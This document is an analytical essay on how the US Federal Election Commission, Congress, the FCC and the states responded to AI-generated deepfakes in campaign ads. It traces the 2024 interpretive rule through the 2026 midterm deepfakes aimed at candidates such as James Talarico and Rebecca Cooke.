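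Cooksey's third conclusion was that the FEC should decide cases as they arise because AI is new. A rule would have to separate unlawful misrepresentation from parody and from ads that are merely misleading, and he thought the agency was not ready to draw those lines in advance. CLC had anticipated this position by quoting his earlier demands for fair notice before enforcement. Cooksey cited CLC's comment only as an example of support for the petition and did not answer the argument about fair notice.

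The interpretive rule partly addresses this concern, since no campaign can now claim it thought AI was exempt. But a campaign will learn the FEC's view on the labelled attack ad only after someone files a complaint and four commissioners agree on the outcome, which may be long after the election. For example, the commissioners did not explain their decision on the Matta Tuchman letter of August 2000 until April 2004.

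Cooksey's last reason was the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Cooksey argued that a rule against deceptive AI ads would probably fail that test even if the FEC kept it "tightly framed within the terms" of part (a), because less restrictive alternatives exist. His supporting citation names disclosure as the alternative. But Public Citizen's rule already exempted any ad that clearly disclosed its AI content, so it was close to a disclosure requirement itself.

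Cooksey's argument would also cast doubt on the statute, because a regulation that only restated part (a) would restrict nothing that Congress had not restricted in 1974. He could reply that a rule aimed only at AI singles out one kind of speech, while the statute does not. CLC's answer, that nobody has a right to defraud voters, is persuasive for a message forged to look as if it came from Smith's own campaign. But it doesn't settle whether Jones's labelled ad is fraud at all, and on that question both sides' constitutional arguments depend on how they read the statute.

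Cooksey added that AI lets people with little money produce good campaign material and helps voters find information. The petition would not have affected those uses. Trainor objected more broadly. He thought the FEC should not have power over AI even if Congress granted it. He asked how much AI in an ad would be too much, and recalled the FEC's long struggle to adapt its rules to the internet.

### The Democrats divide

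*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* (2024) called the interpretive rule "an important and bipartisan step" and "a small piece of the puzzle". The two commissioners credited Dickerson and Trainor with working on it with them. They looked to Congress and the states for broader protection. The Senate Rules Committee had approved bills that summer, and more than a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign ads in 2024. Texas, for example, bans deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, and Florida requires a disclaimer.

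They also acknowledged limits to what regulators can do. They wrote that a candidate attacking an opponent will probably comply with a disclaimer requirement, but a foreign government or other "rogue actor" will not. They put more hope in warnings from intelligence agencies and voters' ability to recognise false information to counter that threat. This fairly describes the limits of any FEC rule, including the one CLC wanted, but it doesn't justify leaving candidates' own duties unclear, since candidates are the people most likely to obey.

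Their claim that the rule provided "sought-after clarity" is too generous, because the rule clarified the least disputed point. Their tactical case is stronger. Three Republicans were opposed, so Democratic votes could not have opened a rulemaking, and Lindenbaum had doubted the agency's authority from the start. The likely alternative was another tie, with the petition still pending on election day. By joining the compromise, the two Democrats got Republican votes for a public statement that AI is no defence. The refusal they signed also omitted the Republicans' sentence approving labelled fabrications. But they helped close the only proceeding in which the FEC might have answered the harder question.

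According to The Regulatory Review, Weintraub expressed alarm in her statement at the spread of political deepfakes and argued that the FEC could have issued a rule before the November election if it had moved faster. She accepted that the statute is limited, but within those limits she wanted the FEC to settle how to recognise fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. These questions concern what section 30124 already means, so the FEC could have answered them without new powers from Congress. The effect of a disclaimer is the question that divides CLC from the objectors.

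The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, was proposing that television and radio stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cooksey wrote to the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, on 3 June 2024 that the proposal would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction. Three days later, Weintraub (2024) welcomed the proposal in *Weintraub Letter to Chairwoman Rosenworcel*, writing that the public "would benefit from greater transparency" about AI in political ads. Cooksey's two positions are compatible, and together they would have left federal regulation of AI in campaign ads almost entirely to Congress.

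Weintraub's plan needed three more votes, which she did not have. According to the Congressional Research Service, the discussion on 19 September suggested that a majority of commissioners believed they lacked authority for broader AI rules. The service also warned that if Congress told the FEC to write AI rules without specifying their content, the commissioners might again fail to find four votes.

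## How CLC judged the outcome, and what the 2026 elections showed

### Reactions to the decision

CLC does not appear to have published an assessment of the FEC's September 2024 decision. The closest statement is an op-ed in The Hill that autumn by Saurav Ghosh, its director of federal campaign finance reform. In *CLC Op-Ed Urges Congress*, a web post introducing the op-ed, CLC wrote that the FEC and other agencies were looking at how existing law could help, "but further action is necessary", and called for new federal laws before November. The post may predate the FEC's vote, since it describes the agency as still considering the matter. Ghosh repeated CLC's 2023 warning that voters who cannot tell whether an ad is real may "simply tune out and turn away".

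Judging by its other positions, CLC probably thought the interpretive rule was inadequate. It had asked for a binding regulation and got a non-binding statement, and the rule closed neither of the gaps CLC had conceded in 2023.

Other groups stated their views explicitly. Before the vote, Public Citizen released a statement on the draft, *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, in which Robert Weissman accused the FEC of preparing to "punt on a simple request" to clarify that existing law prohibits fraudulent deepfakes. Issue One, a political reform group, published *The FEC has abdicated its responsibility*. By contrast, Christopher Mohr, president of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, welcomed the rule as "a vital step" and said the association had asked for just such a clarification.

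Mohr described the rule as covering "deceptive AI-generated political campaign advertisements". That description is too broad, because an ad can deceive viewers without its sponsor posing as someone else.

### The FCC proposal and the two bills

On 19 September 2024, the day the FEC voted, CLC also sought a different remedy at the FCC. Its *CLC Supports FCC Regulation Requiring Disclosure of AI in Campaign Ads* announced a comment urging the FCC to require the on-air notice it had proposed for campaign ads with AI content. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, filed its own supporting comment the same day. The FCC had adopted the proposal on 10 July, according to the Brennan Center (2024).

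The proposal avoided the dispute over who is speaking by putting the duty on the station. A super PAC's ad would need the announcement as much as a candidate's, and nobody would have to decide whether the ad was "damaging". But the proposal covered only broadcasting, while both of the fakes in CLC's 2023 letter had spread on social media, and it would not have banned anything. Two years later it had produced no disclosure requirement. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) noted that September that no federal mandate required AI disclaimers in political ads.

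CLC had endorsed two bipartisan Senate bills earlier in 2024. Trevor Potter wrote to the Senate Rules Committee to support both bills and a third on preparing election administrators for AI.

The AI Transparency in Elections Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, would require a disclaimer on public communications "substantially generated" by AI, including television ads, phone calls and digital ads. According to Campaign Legal Center, the bill covers material alterations but exempts minor ones such as cropping and colour correction. This exemption largely addresses Neil Chilson's objection at the 2023 hearing that every phone camera uses AI, but not Ari Cohn's, because an ad with a harmless synthetic street scene might still need the label. The bill would also make it easier for the FEC to enforce the requirement and impose meaningful fines.

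Under this bill, Jones could no longer defend his cloned recording of Smith by pointing out that he had approved the ad in his own name. He would have to say that the recording was artificial, and leaving that out would itself break the law.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Klobuchar introduced with Josh Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins, goes further. It would ban people from intentionally publishing "materially deceptive" AI-generated political ads meant to influence an election or raise money. The test is whether the content deceives, so the ban would cover a deepfake that openly names its sponsor. It would also cover ads by outside groups. A candidate could sue for damages and to have the ad taken down, without waiting for the FEC. This is close to what Potter requested in 2023. However, CLC described the court remedy as one for targeted candidates, so it is not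 obvious who could sue over a fake election administrator like the one in CLC's own letter.

Neither bill has become law. The 2024 versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported in October that Congress had still not set a federal standard.

### The FEC loses its quorum

The FEC had promised to apply section 30124 to AI case by case, but it could do so for only about seven months after the interpretive rule took effect. The agency lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). After James Trainor left five months later to run for Congress in Texas, only Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard remained.

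Two commissioners cannot issue advisory opinions, so during the 2026 general election campaign nobody could get the kind that Lindenbaum had suggested in 2023 as a faster route than a rule. Two commissioners also cannot approve enforcement actions or, as Michael Beckel pointed out in Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, open an investigation.

The FEC does not appear to have applied section 30124 to any AI-generated ad, before or after it lost its quorum. It keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so complaints about such ads may be among the more than 300 enforcement matters now waiting. About a third of that backlog is approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

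In *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a June 2026 client alert, the law firm Wiley wrote that federal law "does not yet regulate these kinds of ads", meaning deepfakes in political messages. Taken literally, this is wrong, because forging a message from a rival campaign is still illegal. But it suggests that the interpretive rule had done little to make campaigns' advisers see deepfakes as a federal legal risk.

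The Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines on 1 December 2026 to advance two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. If both were confirmed, the FEC would have exactly four members, two from each party, so any one of them could block a case about a deepfake.

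### AI ads in the midterms

Campaigns meanwhile adopted AI quickly. In 2024, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 in spending on ads made at least partly with AI. By May 2026 it had found 33 such ads, with about $20 million in spending, and by early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million. Its October count reached 220 videos and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Spending for the whole midterm campaign totaled $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

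Most of these ads had no AI disclaimer. In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, lacked one, as did more than 70% of the ads in October. The true share may be higher because the researchers found some ads by searching for AI disclaimers, but counted an unlabelled ad only if journalists, an ad-tracking firm or the project's own staff spotted it.

These figures do not measure deception, because the AI content ranged from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's face and voice. Some misleading uses involved no impersonation. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat in the Texas Senate primary, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her own ads, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*. Section 30124 does not cover a candidate who exaggerates her own support, though the Klobuchar–Murkowski bill would probably have required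 a label.

Sean Cooksey's description of the dangers as mostly theoretical was no longer accurate by 2026, although PolitiFact found that AI had not played an outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 election. CLC's fear that voters would give up is harder to confirm. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore", but he meant this as a warning, and the spending totals don't measure whether voters are giving up.

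### The Talarico deepfakes

At least three prominent deepfakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, in 2026. They came from a party committee, an outside group and his opponent, and section 30124(a) applies differently to those sponsors.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released the first in March. The digital ad runs nearly a minute and a half and shows an AI-generated Talarico giving a "dramatic reading" of the real candidate's old social media posts. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) described it as the latest of several NRSC deepfakes that turned Democrats' online quotes into video and audio. The NRSC said the ad carried an AI disclaimer.

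Part (a) applies to a party committee only if it acts as a candidate's agent, and in March the Republicans had not yet chosen their nominee. There is some doubt about this because, according to Lee Goodman, the FEC did not rely on the sender's status as a party committee when it cleared the 1993 NRCC mailer. But even if part (a) did apply to the NRSC, the AI disclaimer would have been a good defence, and Public Citizen's proposed rule exempted clearly labelled ads.

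That exemption rests on the assumption that a label removes the harm. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that deepfake ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake. If she is right, disclosure keeps voters from being fooled about what is real but does much less to protect the targeted candidate. The same limit would apply to the FCC proposal and the Klobuchar–Murkowski bill.

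Citizens for Sanity, an outside group aligned with Trump, ran a cruder ad that showed Talarico in a dress singing about transgender children. Attack ads like this from outside groups fall into the gap that CLC conceded in 2023.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, is the sponsor part (a) clearly binds. In September his campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that it repeated several statements the real Talarico had made, some without their context. Walker wrote that it mixed real and inaccurate statements.

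Like Jones, Paxton was therefore a candidate using an AI-generated depiction of his opponent in an ad under his own name. Under the interpretation that the Republican National Committee and the ACLU had given the FEC, he broke no federal law on impersonation, because nobody could mistake the ad for Talarico's. The rule CLC described in 2023 would have covered any invented statements, unless the ad clearly disclosed the AI. Talarico himself accused his opponents of "lying about a candidate in this race", not of impersonating him.

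Potter's distinction between fabricated speech and misleading edits of real recordings is also hard to apply to the ad. Talarico had said or written some of the words in these ads, but the footage of him speaking them was fake. CLC did not explain in 2023 how to treat fake footage of a person speaking their real words, and by 2026 this had become a standard technique in attack ads.

A rule limited to candidates would also not have covered most of the ad spending in the Texas Senate race. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) counted over $112 million in ad spending on the race between 8 and 27 September. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of it, and Paxton spent almost nothing apart from a share of about $800,000 in ads coordinated with his party. These figures cover all ads, with or without AI.

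### Complaints without a federal referee

A Wisconsin race produced a clearer example of invented speech. In August, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, posted a video in which a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Cooke never said this. Because Van Orden is a federal candidate and posted the video on his own account, it directly raises the question the FEC left open in 2024. Cooke's lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter at the end of September, and he responded with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling the phrase back at her.

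State laws partly filled the gap in federal regulation. About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 of them require disclosure, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Walker cites. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), reported that the Secretary of State is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for a US House seat, broke the state's disclosure law with a series of AI videos. The FEC, which regulates federal campaigns, could not open a case while Oregon was examining the videos.

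Texas has one of the strictest laws, with up to a year in jail for publishing a deepfake video with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to KEYT, a California television station. But the law covers only the 30 days before an election, and both the NRSC's ad, from March, and Paxton's, which was running by mid-September, first appeared before that period. In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over AI ads by the incumbent, Dan Patrick, and argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign took the ads down and called the video "obvious parody".

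### The bill CLC supports in 2026

In July 2026 CLC backed another attempt to amend section 30124, the AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced that month. The bill would extend the section's ban to AI-generated content, apply it to everyone and delete the word "damaging". Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026) lists CLC, Protect Democracy and Public Citizen among the bill's supporters, and presents the changes as bipartisan recommendations from the FEC.

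The bill would close the two gaps CLC had called unacceptable. Citizens for Sanity would have to obey the same ban as Paxton. By deleting "damaging", the bill would also cover a smear that one campaign publishes in a third candidate's name, of the kind Sam Aanestad alleged in 2012. It probably still wouldn't cover the fake election administrator.

Schiff also wants to stop ads that use a candidate's likeness or voice to misrepresent that candidate's positions, but his bill is less certain to do this. In his office's outline, the offence still involves "purporting to act on behalf of" a candidate, and Paxton and Van Orden could both argue that they purported to act only for themselves. The two bills CLC endorsed in 2024 would address such ads more directly, one by requiring a label and the other by banning materially deceptive content.

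House Democrats planned to push legislation on AI in political ads in 2027 if they retook power, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). Democrats won control of the Senate in November, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
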